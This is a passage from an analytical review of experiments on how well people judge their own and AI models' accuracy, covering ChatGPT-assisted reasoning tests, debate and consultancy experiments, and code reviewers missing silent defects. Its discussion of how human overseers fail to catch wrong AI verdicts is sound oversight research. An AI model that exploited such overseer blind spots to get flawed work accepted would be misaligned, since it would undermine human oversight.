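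Jansen's participants, who worked without AI, had overestimated their scores by only 1.4 questions, so AI seemed to have made people much worse at judging their results. But the difference could also have arisen because a different team had tested different people. The second study therefore included its own group without AI.

| | First study, with AI | Second study, with AI | Second study, without AI |
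|---|---|---|---|
| People | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimation | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.88 | 2.44 | 3.59 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 82.5 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 77.0 | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Area under the type-2 curve | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

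People overestimated their scores by almost the same amount with AI as without it, and the margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 of a question either way. Aalto University titled its press release for the published paper *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, but this comparison doesn't support that causal claim.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. Fernandes and colleagues don't say whether they assigned people to the two groups at random. They also excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked without AI but only 5 of the 250 who worked with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

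In the second study, the researchers promised extra money for estimates close to the actual score, though they later paid everyone the full £0.50. Participants with AI still overestimated by slightly more than those in the first study. This is weak evidence about incentives, because the second study had no comparison group without the promised bonus.

For total scores, both studies support claim A, that people's confidence misleads anyone who relies on it. A manager who believed the AI users' estimates in the second study would expect 17 right answers and get 13. But people who worked without AI would mislead the manager just as much.

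### Misjudging oneself or misjudging the AI

In the first study, the error may have come from what participants expected beforehand. Before starting, they expected to get 16.0 of the 20 problems right with AI. After finishing, they estimated that they had got 16.5 right, so doing the problems hardly changed their estimate.

Participants also estimated that ChatGPT would have got 17.7 out of 20 right on its own, about four more than it did. Some people must have given impossible answers above 20, which distorts this average, but two of the four score groups had an ordinary spread of answers and averaged 17.7 and 18.0. The researchers classed 145 of the 246 participants as relying heavily on ChatGPT, based on their descriptions of how they had used it. Someone who copies the AI's answers and thinks it gets 17 out of 20 right will naturally estimate their own score as 17.

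Both before and after using ChatGPT, participants thought they would get 11.6 right without AI. This estimate is probably also too high, since Jansen's participants averaged 9.45, but using ChatGPT did not raise it. Much of the "self-overestimation" therefore seems to be overestimation of ChatGPT.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar asymmetry in estimates of how long simple tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist, would take. People predicted that a task would take 99 seconds without AI, and it took 94. With AI they predicted 43 seconds, but it took 86. One group made the predictions and another did the tasks, and misjudging speed isn't the same as misjudging accuracy. But if people misjudge accuracy in the same way, telling them how often the AI is right may help them more than testing their own skill.

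### Could people tell which answers were wrong?

The area under the type-2 curve for participants' confidence in each answer was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Participants therefore had some sense of which answers were wrong, but not much. This is evidence against the strict form of claim B, that people cannot tell at all.

AI did not noticeably reduce this ability. But the area tends to rise with accuracy, and the AI users got more answers right, so their ability could have fallen slightly even though the areas were equal.

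Fernandes and colleagues also conclude that confidence was uninformative for the 36 of 246 people in the first study whose individual areas were 0.5 or lower. These people may have had as much insight as everyone else, since 20 answers per person are too few to tell. With 13 right and 7 wrong, someone whose true area is 0.62 would score below 0.5 about 18% of the time by chance, and the 36 people are only 15% of the sample.

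The confidence ratings also suggest that the overestimation wasn't caused by asking participants to estimate their total score. In the first study, their average confidence was about 81 out of 100, close to their estimate that they had got 82.5% of the problems right, although a rating on the confidence slider is not strictly a probability.

### Did the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappear?

When people used AI, the Dunning–Kruger pattern was weaker but still visible in the usual graph, even though the finding that drew the most attention was that it vanished. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. In the second, the difference between the bottom and top groups was 0.73 standard deviations with AI and 1.42 without.

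The claim that it disappeared comes from a statistical model. Each person has a skill level θ, and the model relates it to their score and their estimate as follows:

chance of a right answer = Φ(θ)

estimated share of right answers = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive b raises everyone's estimate. A σ above 1 makes estimates change less than skill does. Fernandes and colleagues count the Dunning–Kruger effect as present only if b is positive and σ is above 1.

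In the first study, σ was 1.01 for the AI users and 1.78 for Jansen's participants. In the second, it was 1.13 for participants with AI and 1.53 for those without. The values for AI users were too close to 1 to show the effect.

Even when σ is 1, weak performers can misjudge their scores by more than strong performers do. With the first study's values for AI users (b = 0.45 and σ = 1.01), someone who gets 54% right will estimate 71%, and someone who gets 80% right will estimate 90%. The weaker performer overestimates by 17 points and the stronger by 10, because the stronger is closer to the top of the scale.

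The model also uses the same σ for everyone in a group, so it can't test claim C, that weaker performers have less insight than stronger ones, with or without AI.

#### Shared advice narrows the scores

AI could flatten the graph without changing how well people judge their own work. If everyone pasted each problem into the same AI, got the same reply and copied it, they would all have the same score. There would then be no low scorers to overestimate themselves more than high scorers do.

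Something close to this happened in the first study. More than half the participants (136 of 246) scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. The four "quarters" in the graph contained 110, 59, 55 and 22 people, with only one point between each of the top three groups and the next.

The second study's figures allow a rough test of how much this matters. Without AI, people's average estimate of their own score rose by about 0.29 for each extra right answer. Someone one standard deviation below the average score therefore overestimated by 5.1 questions more than someone one standard deviation above it. With AI, this gap shrank to 2.7 questions, whereas it would have shrunk to 3.5 if AI had narrowed the spread of scores but left the 0.29 unchanged.

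The narrower spread therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the flattening. The rest comes from estimates tracking scores more closely, with a rise of 0.44 for each extra right answer. But the standard error of the difference between 0.29 and 0.44 is about 0.11, so this part could easily be chance. (The order of the calculation matters a little. If we change the slope first and the spread second, the spread accounts for just over half.)

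The model is better evidence than the graph because, in principle, σ doesn't depend on how widely scores are spread. But the model's estimates rely on luck being independent for each answer and each person, while people who copy the same AI share many of its mistakes. If luck were independent, about one in ten people with an accuracy of 70% would score above 16, but nobody did. In the second study, the plausible ranges for σ also overlapped (0.93 to 1.36 with AI and 1.18 to 1.96 without).

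The researchers didn't test the AI users' skill without AI, which is another reason not to conclude that AI made weak and strong reasoners equally good or bad at judging themselves. A low score could come from a weak reasoner or from a good one who rejected ChatGPT's correct answers.

The sample size was also better suited to detecting the pattern than to explaining it. Fernandes and colleagues drew smaller samples from Jansen's data and found that 250 to 300 people were enough to reliably detect a difference between the top and bottom quarters. But chance variation in the scores alone can produce that difference, and Jansen and colleagues needed a far larger sample to test whether people's insight into their own performance varies with skill.

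### Does AI literacy make people overconfident?

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in the press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Participants had rated their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI on a questionnaire. Technical understanding correlated with overestimation at 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. The correlations were 0.10 and 0.14 for critical appraisal, and 0.05 and 0.09 for practical use.

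The link between technical understanding and overestimation is consistent but small. In the first study, people who rated one standard deviation higher on the technical understanding scale overestimated their test scores by about 0.8 of a question more. They gave higher estimates but did about as well on the test as everyone else.

The questionnaire asks people to rate themselves, so it may partly measure how generous their self-ratings are. Someone who readily claims to understand machine learning may also readily claim 18 right answers. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes self-reported and objective measures of AI literacy as misaligned. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' self-ratings did not predict how they managed their use of a language model or how well they did on the task.

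People who overrate their own results can still be good at the task. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people recognise AI-generated video, those who reported more AI literacy performed better but were also more overconfident. To find out whether knowledge of AI causes overconfidence, researchers would need to test that knowledge instead of asking people to rate it.

### Overestimation and ignoring good advice

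An overseer who overestimates their own judgement might also reject good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) looked for this in 249 people who did two sets of six logic problems. Participants first answered each problem alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. The AI was right on four problems in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their six final answers were right.

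In the first set, 101 people overestimated themselves. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people whose estimates were exactly right and 50% for those who underestimated themselves. He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI as a result.

Rejecting the AI's advice could easily cause overestimation, rather than the other way around. Suppose two people both estimate that they got four answers right. One accepts all the AI's answers and does get four right, while the other rejects some of its correct answers and gets two. Only the second counts as an overestimator. Rejecting advice that is right two-thirds of the time usually lowers a person's score, which makes the same estimate too high.

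Six questions are also too few to identify who is miscalibrated. Participants got about 57% of the questions right. Someone who knew this was their long-run accuracy and predicted a score of three or four out of six would still be off by about one question on average. This study is therefore weak evidence for claim A, and it doesn't test claims B or C.

#### Would people have improved without the tutorial?

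Between the two sets, everyone did four more problems. For half the participants, these served as a tutorial that gave the right answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. Among the 87 people in the tutorial groups whose first estimates had been wrong, the average error, ignoring direction, fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the tutorial improved self-assessment.

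But they had selected these people for having made an error, so regression to the mean would reduce the average error even if the tutorial did nothing. There were 124 people in the tutorial groups, and the other 37 had made no error in the first set. The average first error for all 124 was therefore

87 × 1.67 / 124 ≈ 1.17.

If the size of a person's error in one set did not predict its size in the next, the 87 would be expected to average 1.17 in the second set without any tutorial. They averaged 1.14. If some people are consistently worse at estimating, regression to the mean would explain less of the fall, and the tutorial could explain the rest. The published comparison doesn't show how much of the fall, if any, came from the tutorial.

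The apparent harm to underestimators may also be regression to the mean. Their accuracy fell from 73% before the tutorial to 55% after it, while the overestimators' accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, though this rise could be chance. Both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%, and people who score higher than they expected have often been lucky. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made underestimators too confident in themselves, or put them off the AI by showing its mistakes.

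Luck could easily have caused this. Across both sets of six questions, people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If everyone were equally good, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points on 12 questions. A high score on the first six questions is therefore weak evidence that someone will score high on the next six.

He and colleagues also measured how often people kept a right answer when the AI gave a wrong one. The rate fell from 72% to 30% among underestimators and rose from 29% to 52% among overestimators. These changes are large, but the AI was wrong only twice in each set, so each person had at most two chances to keep a right answer against wrong advice.

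The researchers also report that better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the overestimators' gain in accuracy. But they calculated self-assessment as estimate minus score, so any rise in score automatically reduces overestimation. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which analyses how Canadian adults rated their performance on a skills test, avoids such difference scores for a similar reason.

#### What the control groups rule out

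He and colleagues could have settled much of this by picking the people in the groups without the tutorial whose first estimates were wrong and checking whether they improved as much. The published analysis used those groups only to compare everyone's accuracy and reliance on the second set. It found no significant effect of the tutorial, which is evidence against a large average effect on accuracy. But it didn't compare the accuracy of people's estimates, so it doesn't rule out regression to the mean as the cause of the better estimates.

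He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial had no average effect because it helped overestimators and harmed underestimators. Regression to the mean explains the same results without assuming that the tutorial had any effect. The researchers have published their data, so others can test the two explanations by looking at underestimators who had no tutorial. This group should have stayed near 73% on the second set if the tutorial did the harm, but should also have fallen towards 57% if the cause was regression.

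### Does AI separate output from understanding?

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) draws on both of these experiments to argue that AI causes "metacognitive decoupling", rather than simply strengthening the Dunning–Kruger effect, as is commonly believed. Koch uses the term to mean that people's output improves much more than their understanding, their opinion of themselves rises with their output, and their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

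There is decent evidence that people can perform better with AI without getting better at the task themselves. Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students using an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice, but 17% worse than a control group on later tests without AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes an experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers', but the juniors showed no average gain on a later task without it.

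The effect depends on how people use the AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had people practise fraction problems with an assistant that gave full answers only if asked, then take a six-question test without it. These people got 62% right, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of those with the plain version of the assistant ever asked for a full answer.

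The second part of Koch's model is harder to support. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, people scored 3.6 questions higher with AI, and their estimates of their scores were 3.5 higher. This doesn't show that their opinion of themselves rose with their output, because the researchers asked how many problems they had solved using the AI, and a well-calibrated person's estimate would also have risen by 3.6. A better test is how many problems people thought they could solve alone, and in the first study that estimate stayed at 11.6. An hour or so with ChatGPT may be too short to change people's view of their own ability, though months of use could still change it.

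Maier and colleagues' results also count against the third part. All participants predicted their score on the final test. Those who had practised with the plain assistant underestimated their score by 0.53 of a question on average, and those who had practised without AI underestimated theirs by 0.93. The areas under the two groups' type-2 curves, which measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, were 0.70 and 0.75 respectively. Neither measure differed significantly across the study's five groups. Participants were underconfident on average and could partly tell which of their answers were right, which is evidence against claim B.

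Koch's model fits the students in Bastani's study better. According to Maier and colleagues, students who had practised with unrestricted ChatGPT did not recognise that they had done worse on the later test. Most of their practice conversations included at least one request for a solution, so the mismatch between confidence and performance may be limited to people who let the AI do the work.

Koch also uses the model to explain why the Dunning–Kruger graph flattens when people use AI, arguing that weak users produce good output and so become as confident as strong ones. But a narrower spread of scores flattens the graph even if nobody's confidence changes, so the flattening is not evidence for Koch's psychological explanation. Koch presents no new data and acknowledges that the direct evidence comes from a few kinds of task and that most of the studies cover only part of the model.

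Testing the whole model would require each person's score and their own estimate of it, both with and without AI. In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues collected both estimates but only the score with AI. Maier and colleagues collected people's unaided scores and their predictions of those scores, but did not ask them to estimate how well they had done with the assistant.

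## What do experiments with judges and code reviewers show?

An overseer usually has to decide how far to trust an answer that an AI has already given. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on this. In both, the AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

### Trusting a model that is usually right

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions: one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated their probabilities for the answers before and after talking to GPT-3.5, which answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

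Talking to the model raised the average probability that participants gave to its answer from 53% to 81%. That is above the true rate of 75%, but it is weak evidence of too much trust because the researchers averaged the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, and converted the result back to a probability. When most answers are above 50%, this gives a higher figure than averaging the probabilities themselves. For example, if half the participants say 55% and half say 95%, the average probability is 75%, but the log-odds method gives 83%.

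Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. The scoring may explain part of this gap. A response counted as right only if the participant gave the correct answer a probability above 50%, so a 50–50 response always counted as wrong. If 8% of the final responses were 50–50, counting them as half right would raise accuracy to 75%.

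People also had some sense of when the model was wrong. Talking to it multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right, but only by about 2.2 when it was wrong. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer this time, so participants only had to believe it. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by combining its replies to several questions. Participants therefore overcame about a fifth of the model's errors by questioning it, which is evidence against the strict form of claim B, that overseers cannot tell which verdicts are wrong. But this questioning depends partly on the model being inconsistent, so it would work less well on a model whose wrong answers are consistent with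 each other.

### Why seeing both sides helped and hurt

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before talking to it. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. But their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the others.

These scores almost certainly use the doubled version, which sums the squared errors for both answers. The participants who scored 0.329 were 69% accurate. On the single version, they would have scored 0.31 if they had been completely certain of every answer, and it is hard to see how they could have scored worse than that. On the doubled version, always saying 50–50 scores 0.5.

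If a model is usually right, making people doubt it more can improve their scores on its errors but worsen their overall score. Suppose reading both arguments makes someone lower the probability they give to the model's answer from 80% to 65% on every question. Their penalty falls from 1.28 to 0.845 when the model is wrong and rises from 0.08 to 0.245 when it is right. The model is right three times as often as it is wrong, so the average penalty rises from 0.38 to 0.395. If the model were right only half the time, the same change would lower the average from 0.68 to 0.545. Recchia and colleagues explain their result in much the same way and warn that it may not hold in other settings.

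Someone who gave 75% to the model's answer every time would score 0.375, almost the same as people who read both arguments. People who did not read them scored clearly better, so their probabilities contained some information about which answers were wrong. If the researchers had looked only at the model's errors, they would have missed this and concluded that the arguments helped, because anything that makes people doubt every answer improves their scores on the wrong ones.

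### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The second experiment gave people much more time and let them check the AI's claims. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. They stated their probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

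On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people in a later wave, who earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right. Final accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, about the same as GPT-4's 75%.

Among people without the suggestions, the research multiplied the odds they gave to the correct answer by an average of 2.17, which suggests that the research helped. But people can raise these odds without learning which answers are wrong. Because GPT-4 is usually right, someone who raises their confidence in every GPT-4 answer from 75% to 90% multiplies the odds they give to the correct answer by an average of about 1.7.

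The rise in confidence in wrong answers is harder to excuse, because further research should lower people's average confidence in wrong answers if they judge their evidence well. Suppose a search supports GPT-4's answer 80% of the time when the answer is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Someone who starts out 75% confident should go up to 86% if the search supports the answer and down to 50% if it doesn't. On questions that GPT-4 got wrong, their average confidence would therefore fall to 64%.

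Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. One false step can make a long answer wrong, so most of the claims people check may be true. Alternatively, the questions may have been unusually misleading. The researchers had reworded many of them so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the question, and participants may not have known how little a typical search would reveal.

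An extra group of ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points for people who saw GPT-4's answers without the suggestions. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. If everyone in the main experiment had been equally skilled and made mistakes independently, luck alone would have given a standard deviation of about 6 points. The main experiment's scores were closer together than that, presumably because people shared many of GPT-4's mistakes. Those scores are therefore a weak guide to who was good at checking, so this experiment is a poor test of claim C, that weaker overseers have less insight.

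### Knowing when to defer

Earlier results had been more encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) tested people on factual questions from many academic subjects and on questions about long texts. People who could talk to a model did better than the model alone or people without it.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On the factual questions, people whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The questions about texts showed no such difference.

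The experiments suggest that many participants answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted what the model said. This strategy works well when people and models know different things. People need to recognise what they know, but they don't need to recognise when the model is wrong. The benefit should shrink as models learn more of what people know.

The message counts only weakly support this explanation. People probably ask more about hard questions, and they also get more of those wrong, so longer conversations would tend to have more errors even if asking more always helped.

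### Calibration in debates

Researchers who test debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser argue for an answer that is right only half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as advisers in some sessions and GPT-4 in others. The advisers could read a science-fiction story, while the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with AI advisers and trained human judges. The models in both experiments are now old.

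Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) later studied judges who already had opinions on the questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims about the disease. GPT-4o provided the arguments in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Experiment | Setting | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
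| Michael and colleagues | Debate between people | 84% | ECE 0.11 |
| | Consultancy with a person | 74% | ECE 0.17 |
| | Debate between AI models | 78% | ECE 0.16 |
| | Consultancy with an AI model | 80% | ECE 0.17 |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate between AI models | 88% | Better Brier score, underconfident |
| | Consultancy with an AI model | 78% | Worse Brier score |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate between AI models | 70% | Brier score 0.231 |
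| | Consultancy with an AI model | 60% | Brier score 0.335 |

Debate between people had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than consultancy with a person, but debate could have lowered it just by making the questions easier, without helping judges tell when they were right. A judge who always says 85% is overconfident by 11 points if they are right 74% of the time, but by only 1 point if they are right 84% of the time. Chance also adds to both ECEs. Perfectly calibrated judges who spread their confidence evenly between 50% and 100% would still have an average ECE of about 0.06 over the 154 debates between people and 0.07 over the 96 consultancies.

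In the COVID-19 experiment, the Brier scores can be used to partly separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of confidence. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% of the time after consultancies, so the uncertainty part of the score was about 0.21 and 0.24 respectively. That explains only about 0.03 of the 0.10 difference between the total scores, and the rest came from how judges used their confidence.

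Even after a debate, judges would have scored better by stating the same confidence every time. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time and always says 70% scores 0.21. After consultancies, judges scored 0.335, which is bad enough that their confidence must typically have differed from their accuracy by at least 30 percentage points. These results strongly support claim A, that stated confidence misleads people who rely on it.

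Some judges did not use the confidence scale as a probability, but this explains little of the problem. In about 85 of the 896 sessions, judges began with a confidence of 40 or less out of 100 in the answer they had just chosen. If they had meant this as a probability, they should have chosen the other answer. The published rates imply that these judges were right about half the time, so they probably used low numbers to mean they were guessing.

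Michael and colleagues gave judges good reason to report their confidence carefully by ranking them with a proper scoring rule. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. Without the deduction, always saying 50–50 scores −1. Judges of AI debates also averaged about −1, although they were right 78% of the time. A judge with the same accuracy who always gave the chosen answer 78% would have scored −0.76. The rule penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that a few can cancel out the benefit of many right answers.

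#### Which verdicts could a developer trust?

Khan and colleagues found that judges' confidence was useful for deciding which verdicts to accept. In debates where the judge only read the arguments, dropping every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, so about 77% of the dropped verdicts must have been right. Out of every 100 verdicts, rechecking the 35 dropped ones would find about eight of the 12 errors, while rechecking 35 at random would find about four. This single cutoff gives an area under the type-2 curve of about 0.68, so judges could partly tell which of their verdicts were wrong.

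Very high confidence was a weaker sign of accuracy in the earlier experiment. When judges of debates between people were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, only four percentage points above their overall accuracy. In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they reported confidence between 90% and 100%. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in debates between people and overconfident in consultancies with human consultants.

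Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates, but the confidence scale may partly explain this. It stopped at 95%, so judges could not report feeling certain, and random slips near the top could only lower their answers. The researchers had also selected 21 of the original 30 judges after a test phase, so the results may not hold for ordinary overseers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) again finds that highly confident judgments after a debate are more reliable. This is evidence that confidence helps distinguish correct judgments from incorrect ones, but it doesn't establish that judges who say they are 90% confident are right 90% of the time. The study also finds that judges who start with low confidence benefit more from debate. That could happen even if debate were equally good at correcting everyone's mistakes, because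 unsure judges are usually wrong more often and so have more mistakes to correct.

Consultancy is also a harder test than most oversight because the AI argues for the wrong answer about half the time. Judges who are used to a more accurate AI may look overconfident for the same reason that people do when given trick questions.

### Why confident misses don't prove overconfidence

In the coding-agent study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent defects they missed. Because this figure counts only missed defects, it doesn't prove that participants were overconfident.

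Suppose perfectly calibrated reviewers approve 1,000 code changes with 90% confidence each. About 100 of the changes will be defective, and all of these misses will be confident ones despite the reviewers' perfect calibration.

To test claim A, we need to know how many of the confident handoffs were right. Participants repaired the other 28 of the 71 silent defects. Even if they rated their confidence 4 or 5 on all 28, only 28 of their 62 confident handoffs in these tasks would have been right (45%). That is a poor record, but it does not represent participants' work as a whole, because every one of these tasks started with defective code that passed the checks.

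In 72 of the other 143 tasks with a recorded outcome, the agent's code was correct from the start. In the remaining 71, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Suppose participants handed off correct code in all 143, and gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 80% of their correct handoffs across the whole study. They would then have made about 170 confident handoffs, 80% of them correct, so a team lead who took a rating of 4 to mean "probably fine" would not be badly misled.

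(The rise in confidence after online research is different. Recchia and colleagues also looked at wrong answers there, but they compared people's confidence before and after new evidence, and good use of that evidence should have lowered it.)

#### A rating of 4 is not 80%

Whether 80% accuracy would match participants' confidence depends on what they meant by their ratings. Their average rating on the silent-defect tasks was 4.13 out of 5. That is 78% confidence if 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, 83% if participants thought of the rating as a fraction of 5, and 89% if 1 means a coin flip and 5 means certainty. If the average rating were the same across the whole study, participants could be slightly underconfident, slightly overconfident or 9 points overconfident, depending on which conversion the researcher chooses.

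On the silent-defect tasks alone, all three conversions are far above the actual success rate of 39%. Participants therefore appear to have been overconfident about code with this kind of defect, though not necessarily in their ordinary work.

#### The stronger finding

Across both rounds, participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect (about 4.05) as when they caught one (about 4.25). This is better evidence because it includes both successes and failures, doesn't require converting ratings into probabilities, and doesn't depend on how common silent defects are. It is evidence about claim B because a team lead could not use ratings this similar to find the faulty handoffs.

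Confidence also changed little between tasks that differed greatly in difficulty.

| Programming task | Defects caught | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping class times | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Building attendance lists | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Finding the latest status of equipment | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Ordering a waiting list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merging duplicate tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
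| Calculating members' charges | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants were most confident on the task where they did best, but they were no less confident when they caught one defect in 12 than when they caught three or four. After they saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they caught rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. The mismatch between their confidence and performance shrank because performance improved, while average confidence hardly changed (from 4.17 to 4.09).

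The sample is too small to show that confidence was unrelated to accuracy. If ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error on the 0.2-point difference would be about 0.4 points either way, so the true difference could be zero, or it could be more than half a point.

Kaufman and Murali and their colleagues found much the same with 86 programmers, whose average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 whether or not an assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. They were right only about 61% of the time, which limited how well their confidence could track their accuracy. Under the signal-detection assumptions used earlier, someone this accurate would reach an area under the type-2 curve of only about 0.60, even with perfect insight. Flat confidence is therefore less surprising here than it would be among very accurate reviewers.

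### Do reviewers know how carefully they checked?

Most participants in the coding-agent study did check the code. In only six of the 71 silent-defect tasks did they rely entirely on the automated checks. But in 23 of the 43 misses, their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five, they tested for a different problem, and in another five they produced evidence of the defect without recognising it. In four they recognised the defect but did not fix it. (The remaining six misses were the tasks with no extra checks.)

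A generic check can raise someone's confidence even if it can't reveal the defect, which may be why confidence varied so little. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had checked the one they caught more thoroughly, and only one said less thoroughly.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings. When people rated themselves more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often. But people who usually gave high ratings did not reliably spend longer or run more tests than others. A team lead would learn more from seeing a reviewer's rating drop from the usual 5 to 3 than from comparing one reviewer's 5 with another's 4.

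Participants rated their thoroughness after finishing the task, which is a problem because someone who has just found and repaired a defect knows that their checking worked and may rate it higher for that reason. Time spent has the same problem because repairs take time. It averaged 10.8 minutes for caught defects and 5.8 minutes for missed ones.

The assertion study avoids part of this problem because its participants did not have to repair anything. They spent an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. When the assertion was correct, they took about the same time whether or not they judged it correctly. Careful checking may help people find errors, or people who already suspect an error may spend longer confirming it.

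Thoroughness can warn of missed defects only if it is lower when reviewers miss a defect than when they approve correct code. Comparing missed defects with caught ones cannot test this, because a reviewer who catches a defect already knows something is wrong. The team lead needs the warning to tell missed defects from correct code, since both arrive as finished work.

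## Can an AI's presentation raise confidence without raising accuracy?

An AI can give the same answer in one line or with a page of reasons, and can begin it with "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Researchers can randomly assign people to see different versions and compare their confidence. This avoids most of the problems that make overconfidence hard to interpret in a single group.

### What random assignment rules out

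Suppose 400 reviewers judge the same 50 AI answers, of which 35 (70%) are right. Each reviewer is randomly assigned to see either the answers alone or the answers with long explanations. On average, reviewers are 72% confident that each answer is right without explanations and 84% confident with them. Both groups' reports are noisy, but both groups use the same scale and face the same questions, including any tricky ones. Regression to the mean can't explain the gap either, because neither group was chosen for its extreme scores. With groups this large, a 12-point gap is very unlikely to be luck, so the explanations almost certainly caused it.

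The gap also proves that at least one group is miscalibrated, even if we don't know how many answers were right. If c₁ and c₂ are the two groups' average confidence and a is the accuracy of the answers, then

|c₁ − a| + |c₂ − a| ≥ |c₁ − c₂|.

If two errors add up to at least 12 points, at least one of them must be 6 points or more. Once we know that accuracy (a) is 70%, we can tell that people with explanations are 14 points too confident, while people without them are only 2 points too confident.

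A good explanation should raise people's confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. If they were already calibrated, their average confidence should stay at 70%, so researchers need to measure discrimination as well as average confidence. The inequality applies only to confidence in the AI's output. An explanation can change people's verdicts, so two groups' verdicts may differ in accuracy even when the outputs are identical.

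The 100% limit on reported confidence can still distort the comparison, because a persuasive presentation pushes one group closer to it. Suppose people's reports contain random error with a standard deviation of 14 points, as in the general-knowledge data discussed earlier, and can't go above 100%. A presentation that raises people's private confidence from 88% to 98% will then raise their average report by only about 7 points. The limit usually makes a real effect look smaller, but it can also create a false one if the presentation makes reports less noisy. If both groups feel 95% sure, but the random error in their reports has a standard deviation of 14 points in one group and 5 in the other, their average reports will be about 91.5% and 94.5%. Random assignment also no longer ensures that the groups are comparable if more people drop out of one, for example because they find long explanations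 tedious.

### Longer explanations

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the models' default explanations.

The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which users normally don't see. They defined the calibration gap as the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap as the difference between their areas under the curve.

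| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Area under the curve, model | Area under the curve, people |
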